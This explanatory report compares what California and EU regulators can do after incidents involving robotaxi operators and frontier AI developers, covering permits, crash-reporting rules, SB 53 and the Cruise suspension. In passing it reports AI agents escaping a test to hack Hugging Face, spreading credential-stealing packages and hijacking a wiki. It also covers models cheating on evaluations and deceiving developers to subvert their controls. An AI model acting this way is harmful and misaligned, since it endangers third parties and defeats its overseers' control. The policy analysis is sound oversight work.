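# What regulators can do after an incident: robotaxi operators and frontier AI developers compared

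## The two industries, their regulators and the powers to be compared

A robotaxi operator is a company that carries passengers in cars driven by software, with no human driver on board. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Public authorities have quite different powers over the two after either causes harm. California had an example of each in 2026. In November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from all freeways after some entered a construction closure (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Earlier that year, in July, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing them) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,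 and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI tools and data. The state said this intrusion fell below the reporting threshold in its frontier AI law (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

California also acted against OpenAI. On November 16, a day before news of the Waymo order broke, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the intrusion. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The DMV could issue the Waymo order itself, but the attorney general has to persuade a court first. Both powers are forms of post-incident leverage, meaning what an authority can make a company do, stop doing or pay after something has gone wrong.

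### The two industries

California's legislature first let companies test autonomous vehicles on public roads in 2012, and DMV rules for driverless cars took effect in April 2018. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in June, reports that 36 companies hold a permit to test with a human driver in the car. Six have received a permit for driverless testing, and three have received one for driverless deployment, which can include charging passengers. The paper names Waymo as the only current holder of a deployment permit, though elsewhere it says "one or two" companies have one. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and by September 2025 they were making over a million passenger trips a month in California. Cruise, a General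 Motors company and once Waymo's main rival, lost its driverless permits after a crash in October 2023 and never got them back.

Crashes are frequent enough to count, and most are minor. Companies across the US reported 927 in the twelve months before the hearing. Since federal reporting began in 2021, they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. The industry is also still fairly concentrated. Waymo has 13 operating areas in the whole country, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

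Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California's lawmakers defined the industry by computing power and revenue because it has no obvious equivalent of a car. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue counts as "large" and has extra duties. The law, formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act but usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

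A robotaxi does one job on particular roads, while a frontier model can write, program and operate other software for anyone with access, almost anywhere with an internet connection. The developer's staff also run the model before the public can. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, came from experimental models that OpenAI was testing. These differences make harm from a frontier model harder to locate and count. California has no official total of AI incidents to compare with the crash figures. The first of its anonymized, aggregated yearly summaries is due from January 2027, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

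### Who holds which role

Two state agencies decide whether a robotaxi service may run in California. The DMV issues the permit a company needs to test or run driverless cars on public roads. Since April 2026 it can also impose an operational restriction, which limits part of what a permit allows, such as fleet size, road type, hours or weather. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the commercial passenger service itself. In August 2023 it approved Cruise's expansion to round-the-clock commercial operation. Local government has much less power. When San Francisco's county transportation authority objected to Waymo's plans for the city in January 2023, it asked the CPUC to reject them.

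The federal agencies do not issue these permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles as products. Its Standing General Order of 2021, since amended, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and the agency can investigate when it suspects a safety defect, meaning a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety. If a vehicle has such a defect, the manufacturer must carry out a recall, which involves notifying NHTSA and fixing the flaw. For driving software, the fix is usually an update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone, order a recall or suspend a permit.

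On the AI side, most regulatory work falls to bodies with much wider remits. California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the reports of critical safety incidents that SB 53 requires frontier developers to file. It must review developers' reports and may pass them on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 does not give it the power to order a model changed or withdrawn. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek civil penalties for breaches. The attorney general can also use laws that are not specific to AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the OpenAI suit, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

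New York and Illinois have frameworks similar to SB 53 and their own authorities to apply them. The closest thing to a federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy and can demand documents and testimony from companies. The EU has a more specialized body, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act provides for information requests, model evaluations, and measures to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the AI Office comes closer than the American bodies to the role NHTSA has for cars.

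### Five questions about leverage

Asking whether a regulator "can do anything" is too coarse for authorities this different. Post-incident leverage splits into five questions, and an authority can do well on one and badly on the next:

1. Does the authority learn of the event? The company may have a duty to report it. Otherwise the authority depends on victims, journalists or the company's own decision to go public.
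2. Can it get the evidence? The video, logs and internal messages that explain an incident are usually in the company's hands, so a report of a few lines may settle very little.
3. Can it stop or limit the activity? This covers everything from a ban on one type of road to the withdrawal of a product, and it matters a lot whether the authority can act alone or needs a court.
4. Can it require a correction? An authority might make a company fix its software while the service keeps running, or shut the service down and leave the company to work out the fix.
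5. Can it punish? Fines and the surrender of profits belong here. They do nothing for the people already harmed (unless some of the money goes to them), but they change what the next incident would cost.

The DMV has for years had strong power to stop robotaxi operators, because it can suspend their permits, but it has not always had good information about incidents. When driverless cars stalled in traffic and had to be moved, the DMV learned of it only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. New reporting rules in the April 2026 regulations address that gap. Traffic enforcement is also more lenient for robotaxis than for human drivers. A police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can issue the company a notice of noncompliance, but the notice has no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would get a ticket.

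In OpenAI's case, by contrast, California learned of the intrusion without a mandatory report because the company had announced it, but getting the details was harder. The attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on that allegation, but it illustrates why a legal right to evidence should be considered separately from actually having the evidence.

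### Permission in advance and penalties afterwards

Much of the difference in regulators' leverage comes from what a company had to do before it started operating. Robotaxi operators in California need permits. Under the 2026 rules, an ordinary-sized vehicle must cover 50,000 miles of testing with a driver on board before the company can get a driverless permit for it, and a company that wants to deploy must certify that its vehicles can follow the rules of the road. A regulator that grants permission can later restrict or revoke it. The Waymo freeway order took effect on November 11, six days after the first of the November incidents that led to it, and keeps the company's cars off the freeway until Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

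Frontier developers in California do not need an official's approval to release a model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new model, but no official has to approve either document. If something goes wrong, the authority's main recourse is to show that the company broke a rule and seek a penalty, and the company can normally carry on until a court orders otherwise. Bonta's suit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, and filing it did not by itself change anything OpenAI does.

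Penalties can still be effective. A company that thinks a large fine is likely has a reason to take care before anyone orders it to. The strength of that reason depends on how large the fine is relative to the company's revenue and how likely the authority is to discover the violation and win its case.

The distinction between permission and penalty does not exactly match the distinction between cars and AI. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency steps in later through investigations and recalls. Courts can also go beyond penalties and issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, which California is seeking among other remedies in the OpenAI case. A power over permits can also be too drastic to use. Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke permits, and in August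 2023, after a run of disruptive incidents, it chose to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet instead.

### Two explanations

Robotaxi operators face stricter treatment than frontier AI developers on at least some of the five questions, above all on whether an authority can stop the activity. This difference has two broad explanations.

According to the institutional explanation, robotaxis get stricter treatment because the powers to impose it already existed. States were registering vehicles and licensing drivers long before software could drive, and federal recalls are decades old. When autonomous cars arrived, California's legislature could assign their regulation to a department that already dealt with vehicles. There was no such department for AI models. An attorney general who wanted to act against a frontier developer had general business law and, from 2026, a new statute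 mostly about disclosure. If this explanation is right, the difference in treatment could have arisen even if everyone involved had thought the two technologies equally risky.

According to the risk-judgment explanation, lawmakers or regulators judged the risks of robotaxis less acceptable than those of frontier models. They may have done so because a car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, and it is usually clear afterwards which car did it. With frontier models, lawmakers may have thought the harms too uncertain, or the benefits too large, to justify a power to halt them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks locking in bad policy and waiting leaves society exposed. On that account, SB 53 is a way to gather evidence first, by letting companies design their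 own safeguards and disclose them while government bodies check the claims.

The less acceptable risk need not be the larger one. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. No recorded robotaxi crash comes near either threshold. A lawmaker could believe that the worst AI outcomes are far worse than any car crash and still tolerate the AI risk more readily, because it seems remote or because nobody knows which restriction would reduce it.

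The two explanations imply different evidence. If existing institutions account for the gap, strictness should depend on which agency and statute happened to cover a technology, and authorities with strong powers over AI should be about as willing to use them as the DMV is to use its own. If a judgment about risk accounts for it, lawmakers should sometimes have considered stronger AI powers and rejected them because of how they weighed the dangers. Both explanations could be partly true. The powers over cars began as a response to a judgment that cars were dangerous, and a legislature that notices a gap in its powers over AI and leaves it open has also made a choice.

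## Incident reports: what regulators learn, and how soon

Regulators can't use their other powers in response to an incident unless they learn about it. For robotaxis, they learn mainly through NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required crash reports since 2021. Frontier developers' reporting duties are newer. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, all with a much higher threshold for reportable incidents than NHTSA sets for crashes.

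### How the federal crash order works

NHTSA issued the order under a general power that predates driverless cars. The federal vehicle safety statute (49 U.S.C. 30166) lets the agency require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". NHTSA treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so it needed no new law to demand reports about it. According to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its existing "early warning" reports were not enough because they came quarterly, covered a death only if a third party had made a claim or alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automated driving.

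The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It binds only companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. As of May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, software suppliers and companies that operate automated vehicles. The order covers prototypes as well as finished products. It also covers driver-assistance systems, which require a human to keep watching the road, but the duties for those systems are lighter.

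A crash is reportable if it happens on a public road in the US and the automated system was engaged at the time or in the 30 seconds before. A crash means "any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user", or between a vehicle and property, that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can count as involved without hitting anything, for example if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to a collision between two other vehicles.

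The deadline depends on severity. A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user". Reports of less serious robotaxi crashes are due by the 15th of the following month. They are required if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if it is smaller but the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle. A company therefore usually doesn't have to report a light scrape caused by another driver while the robotaxi was standing still.

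The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA defines broadly. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough even if the company has not verified the facts, so it cannot delay its report while its engineers work out what happened. If it later learns something materially different about a serious crash, it has to file an update.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, including the company's name, the vehicle model, the month and a description of the crash. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions its software was designed for, and the narrative. The agency reasons that the other details of a crash are widely available, for example from the police. On the web page with the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that first reports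 may be incomplete and that companies do not report mileage. This makes the raw totals a poor way to rank companies by safety.

A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also refer the company to the Justice Department, which can sue to get the answers. Requiring full and truthful reports matters because a company can file promptly and leave out the worst part, as Cruise did after its October 2023 crash.

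### What changed in 2025 and what happened in 2026

The third amendment made the order less demanding by giving companies five days to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user. Previously, they had one day to report and ten days to update that report. NHTSA gave two reasons for the longer deadline. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often took several days to begin. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly right after a particularly notable crash, before filing the formal report.

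The amendment narrowed the other duties too. Companies had to report every robotaxi crash, however slight, until the $1,000 threshold and its exceptions replaced that rule. They no longer have to file a monthly report when nothing happened, and two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information.

NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes just because a vehicle needed towing. The nonprofit Consumer Reports criticized that change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) and said the amendment did nothing about "drastically underreported" crashes. The criticism applies mainly to privately owned cars with driver assistance. NHTSA acknowledges that the makers of these cars may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Robotaxi operators have less excuse for missing crashes because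 their cars carry cameras and other sensors and tend to have good systems for sending data back.

The order did not change further in 2026, at least through May, and by its own terms it lasts until April 2028. Federal law also requires the White House budget office to approve the data collection, and the last approval ran for three years from March 2023. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in late May, the agency asked for another three years and said it would keep the order in its current form. It also planned to turn the order into a formal regulation but had not yet proposed one. A regulation would be more durable because an agency generally needs public notice and comment to repeal it. Repeal was a real risk. Consumer Reports cites a Reuters story from late 2024 in which one of Donald Trump's transition teams recommended scrapping the program.

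The California State Assembly's crash figures come from the federal reports. Of the 218 injury crashes since 2021, 183 involved minor injuries. California had 1,352 of all reported crashes, Arizona 435 and Texas 237, and no other state reached 100. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable automated-driving crashes a year, nearly six times the 927 in the Assembly's latest annual count. That estimate looks high even if fleets grow quickly.

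### California's extra reports

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane without hitting anything has not crashed, so the federal order does not cover it. When a power outage knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call, according to the California State Assembly.

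Under the DMV's April 2026 regulations, companies must report a "vehicle immobilization". This happens when a driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely. The report must include how long the car was stuck, what the company tried, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Even this definition might miss many of the December stops, because Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips.

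The DMV also gets total miles traveled, which NHTSA declined to add to its own form. The mileage data should let the state calculate crash rates. Companies must report each time a test driver had to take over because of a system failure, and companies with testing permits must report hard braking on faster roads. The hard-braking reports come close to the near-miss reporting that NHTSA rejected as too burdensome. The new requirements replace the DMV's old "disengagement" reports, which recorded when the automated system switched off or a human took over.

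Every permit holder must now report crashes to the state. The 2018 rules did not require this of companies with a deployment permit, though they sent the data anyway. The new reports use the federal format, and companies must keep filing them even if the federal government abolishes its own reporting requirement. NHTSA would instead prefer a single federal requirement to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules.

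### What frontier developers must report

SB 53 requires a report when a frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident. There are four kinds. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, so these categories decide what developers have to report in all three states:

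- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
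- The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", does so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and does so in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In California, a frontier AI developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

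A California report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, whereas NHTSA requires updates. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will get only the anonymized yearly summary.

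Cal OES can learn of a problem in two other ways. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. Large developers must also send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The word "any" weakens this duty considerably, because a company has less to summarize if it does less assessment.

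The EU's rule is wider but also harder to interpret. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights;
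- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) points out a problem with this definition, which legislators wrote for "AI systems", meaning products set up for particular uses, before they added the chapter on general-purpose models. "Property" also seems to mean only physical objects, which would leave out many cyberattacks.

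The European Commission has tried to fix this through guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, counts them too. The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Neither document binds the courts. It is also uncertain how far the duty applies to models that a company uses internally and has never put on the EU market.

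| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order (robotaxis) | A crash on a public road with automated driving engaged at the time or in the 30 seconds before, above low thresholds for harm or damage | Five days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for the rest | NHTSA | Most of each report, with the company's name, monthly |
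| SB 53 (RAISE and SB 315 have the same triggers) | Weight theft or loss of control that injures or kills; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | California: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger; New York: 72 hours | California: Cal OES, or an authority such as the police for imminent danger; New York and Illinois: state authorities | California: an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
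| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; under the guidelines and code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |

### Visible events and contested findings

The biggest difference is in what triggers a report. If a robotaxi bumps a cyclist, who allegedly has a bruise and rides away, the company has to tell NHTSA within five days, even if the cyclist ran a red light. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer has nothing to report under SB 53, although the theft is probably a much more important event. Under the EU code, the developer would probably have five days to report it, because the Commission's guidelines give copying out a model's weights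 as an example of a serious breach.

NHTSA describes its definition of a crash as "broad and objective", meant to spare companies subjective judgments about what counts. Under the federal order, a death in a crash with the driver-assistance system engaged is enough to require a report, and the cause is determined later. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a Texas crash in which a car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That finding matters for deciding whether Tesla's software was defective, but the duty to report does not depend on it.

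Under SB 53's deception trigger, by contrast, the duty to report applies only after someone decides that the model deceived its developer, that the test was not designed to elicit the deception, and that the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena argue that a company often cannot settle such questions without more information, which incident reports are meant to provide. They are right, and the problem is worse because the company making the decision may prefer not to report. California's position that the OpenAI intrusion fell below the threshold shows that the problem arises in practice.

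The EU's broader wording does not guarantee a report either. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI apparently did not report this to the AI Office, and LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty was at least part of the reason. OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how outside researchers discovered that one. Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, however well the rules define what must be reported.

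The agencies' powers explain part of the contrast. Under its existing statute, NHTSA could issue a broad order, see what reports came in and amend the order three times. Cal OES cannot change SB 53's categories by regulation. But the high threshold was also the legislature's choice, because it could have made visible events the triggers when it wrote SB 53.

California may change which incidents SB 53 requires developers to report. Executive Order N-9-26 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes requiring reports of weight theft, autonomous cyberattacks by a model, damage to critical infrastructure and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm. It would also extend the requirement to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. SB 53 currently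 requires reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and encourages them for the rest, though more efficient training will probably produce very capable models below that threshold.

### Who keeps the evidence and who investigates

A report to NHTSA is meant to help the agency decide what to investigate. NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says it also checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. It can then demand more data from the company or open a defect investigation. The agency set the five-day deadline partly because it believes useful information could disappear if reports arrive later.

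To deploy a driverless car in California, a company must certify that the car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the state's Vehicle Code requires the company to preserve that data for three years. When a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance to a robotaxi, the DMV can ask for video from the stop, the car's speed and acceleration, and the braking and steering commands. A company that ignores a preliminary information request from the DMV now risks action against its permit.

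The company has 72 hours to forward a notice of noncompliance to the DMV, or 24 if the officer flags a danger of injury. But the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the California State Assembly's paper, it is unclear how the department would find out if a company failed to forward one.

The NTSB can investigate robotaxi crashes, and frontier AI has no equivalent body. Because the NTSB issues no permits and negotiates no penalties, it can follow the evidence to the driver, the software, the road or the regulator. It investigates only a small share of crashes, which leaves out most robotaxi incidents, but it publishes its own account of the worst ones, so the public doesn't have to rely on the company's.

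LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require frontier AI developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the companies must keep. These omissions matter a great deal for AI agents. A car crash leaves skid marks, damage and often witnesses, but the only record of what an agent did may be logs on the servers of the developer and the victims, which either could delete in the ordinary course of business.

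SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to order a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. California's Department of Justice can use its general investigative powers, as it has with OpenAI. LawAI wants Cal OES to have its own powers to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Under LawAI's proposal, developers would also have to preserve evidence for five years. The EU's code of practice already asks its signatories to keep incident documentation for at least that long. Illinois instead requires an annual independent audit, which may catch sloppy practices but is a poor substitute for an investigation that begins while the logs are fresh.

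Arnold and Llerena write that after an AI agent escapes from a test, such an investigator would want to know how hard the test environment was to break out of, what instructions and incentives the agent had, when the company noticed, and whether anything similar had happened before. A report with only a date and a short plain statement would cover almost none of this.

### The case against broad model reporting

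Broader reporting duties could make important reports harder to find among trivial ones. NHTSA's experience gives this objection some support. After thousands of reports, the agency concluded that it rarely learned much from minor "fender benders". The problem could be far worse with AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. If developers had to report every attempt to get around their controls, a single test run might generate dozens of reports, and Cal OES would have to work out which attempts were dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California has to make as it implements SB 53.

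NHTSA dealt with noise by requiring a broad range of reports at first and then dropping those it did not need. A regulator that starts with almost no reports cannot learn which ones to drop. Regulators can also set different deadlines, as NHTSA does with its five-day and monthly reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach for AI, with a quick notice for the most severe incidents and periodic or later reports for the others.

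Crash reports cost companies little. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that labor costs about $2.4 million a year across all companies, including makers of driver-assistance systems. A useful report on an escaped agent would take much longer, but the expense is unlikely to seriously burden companies with over $500 million in revenue. It might be a greater burden for smaller frontier developers.

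Causation is a harder problem. If a criminal uses a model to help write malicious software, the model is one contributor among several, and the developer may never hear about the attack. A car crash has a place, a time and a short list of vehicles, but a harm involving a model often has nothing comparable. The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" could cover a huge number of such cases or very few, depending on how it is interpreted. These difficulties are a good argument against a duty to report every harm in which a model played some part. They are a much weaker argument against LawAI's proposed triggers, since a developer can usually tell that someone has stolen its weights without tracing any later harm. The Commission has also made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

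A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The car data already has a version of this problem, because a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. The temptation is greater for AI developers, since they decide how closely to monitor their own agents. LawAI would require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not escape the duty through ignorance. A state may struggle to judge whether those procedures are reasonable, at least until it has staff who understand them.

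NHTSA can publish most of a crash report because the police and bystanders already know much of what is in it, but a report on an AI incident might describe an unpatched software flaw or a method that other people could copy. SB 53 keeps these reports out of public records and requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on. These risks are a sensible reason to delay or limit publication, but they do not justify keeping the government uninformed. The current law arguably keeps too much secret, because it lets Cal OES share a report within government but does not provide for warning another developer whose models might fail in the same way.

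## How California suspends or restricts a robotaxi permit

An incident report is most useful when the agency that reads it can act on it, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can through its permits. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, its only other option was to leave them in place. By November 2026 it could also restrict a permit, and it barred Waymo from freeways while letting the rest of the service continue.

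### The permit ladder

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) prohibits anyone from operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on the state's public roads except as the Vehicle Code and the DMV's regulations permit. Ordinary carmakers face no comparable prohibition because they certify their own cars. The legislature gave the existing DMV this new permit power in 2012, specifically for autonomous vehicles. This complicates the institutional explanation, because the DMV did not simply inherit its power over robotaxis from the era of human drivers.

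A company works its way up through three permits. The mileage figures below are for ordinary-sized vehicles under the 2026 rules.

| Permit | What it allows | Testing before the next step | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Autonomous driving with a test driver in the car | 50,000 miles | Two years, renewable |
| Driverless testing | Autonomous driving with nobody at the wheel | Another 50,000 miles | Two years, renewable |
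| Deployment | Service to the public, including paid rides | None | Until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles. Heavy trucks, which the DMV excluded until April 2026, need 500,000 miles at each step. The 2018 rules had no mileage requirement. According to the law firm Covington, the April rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements for carrying passengers.

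A deployment permit covers the areas, roads, speeds and weather that the company designed its cars to handle. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get approval before making any of seven kinds of change, including a new type of road, a new area, different operating hours and a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. An application for such a change requires at least 25,000 more miles of testing. Since the DMV approves a type of road separately, it makes sense that it can also withdraw that approval separately.

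Before it approves deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington points out that the regulations don't define the phrase. This gives the DMV wide discretion to grant or withdraw permits.

### Two speeds of suspension

The DMV must ordinarily give a company 30 days' written notice before suspending its permit. A company that wants a hearing before the suspension takes effect has ten days to request one. If the DMV has not held the hearing and reached a decision by the end of the notice period, the suspension does not take effect until it has. The DMV can use this procedure for failures such as lapsed insurance or an unanswered information request, or when it has any other good reason to think that the company's driving poses an unreasonable risk.

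An emergency suspension takes effect before the company can contest it. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, and the suspension stays in force in the meantime. At the hearing, the company has to show why the suspension should not continue. The DMV's director presides or appoints a DMV officer or employee to preside, which means the agency that issued the order is also the first to review it.

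At the time of the Cruise crash, the DMV could immediately suspend a deployment permit even if no one had been hurt. It could do so if the company had lost its manufacturer's license, deployed functions it had not disclosed, or misrepresented safety information. It could also do so if NHTSA found that the technology disabled required safety equipment, if the driving system was under an open recall, or if the DMV concluded from the cars' performance that they were not safe for the public.

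### Cruise, from August to October 2023

Cruise's trouble with the DMV began within days of the CPUC's decision to let it expand. Its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. According to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*, the company then agreed to a DMV request to halve its San Francisco fleet. The DMV had not ordered the cut, but Cruise must have known what the DMV could do if it refused.

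On October 2, near Market and Fifth streets in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her. Because its software had detected a collision, the car then tried to pull over to avoid further danger. The woman was underneath the car, which dragged her about 20 feet before its final stop. She suffered serious injuries.

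Cruise and the DMV gave different accounts of what happened next. In its suspension order, the DMV said that Cruise had neither handed over video of the car's movement after its initial stop nor reported that movement. The DMV learned of the pullover from another department, requested the additional footage and received it on October 13. The California State Assembly's paper says Cruise was accused of pausing the video before the part that showed the dragging. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, obtained the order and quoted it as saying that the maneuver "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

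Cruise replied that it had shared information, including video, with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA. This doesn't really answer the DMV's complaint, because a company can share a video and still leave out the most important few seconds.

On October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for testing and one for deployment, with immediate effect. The Assembly's paper uses the word "revoked", but the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) uses "suspending" and refers to steps that Cruise could take to apply for reinstatement. The statement cites four provisions of the state's regulations:

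- Section 228.20(b)(6): judging by their performance, the DMV had determined that the company's vehicles were not safe for the public's operation.
- Section 228.20(b)(3): the company had misrepresented information about the safety of its autonomous technology.
- Section 227.42(b)(5): an act or omission by the company, or by someone working for it, had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
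- Section 227.42(c): the company was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension of a testing permit for the safety of people on the road.

The order did not affect Cruise's remaining permit, so the company could still test its cars with a safety driver. The CPUC quickly issued its own order suspending Cruise's permission to carry members of the public, whether or not they paid.

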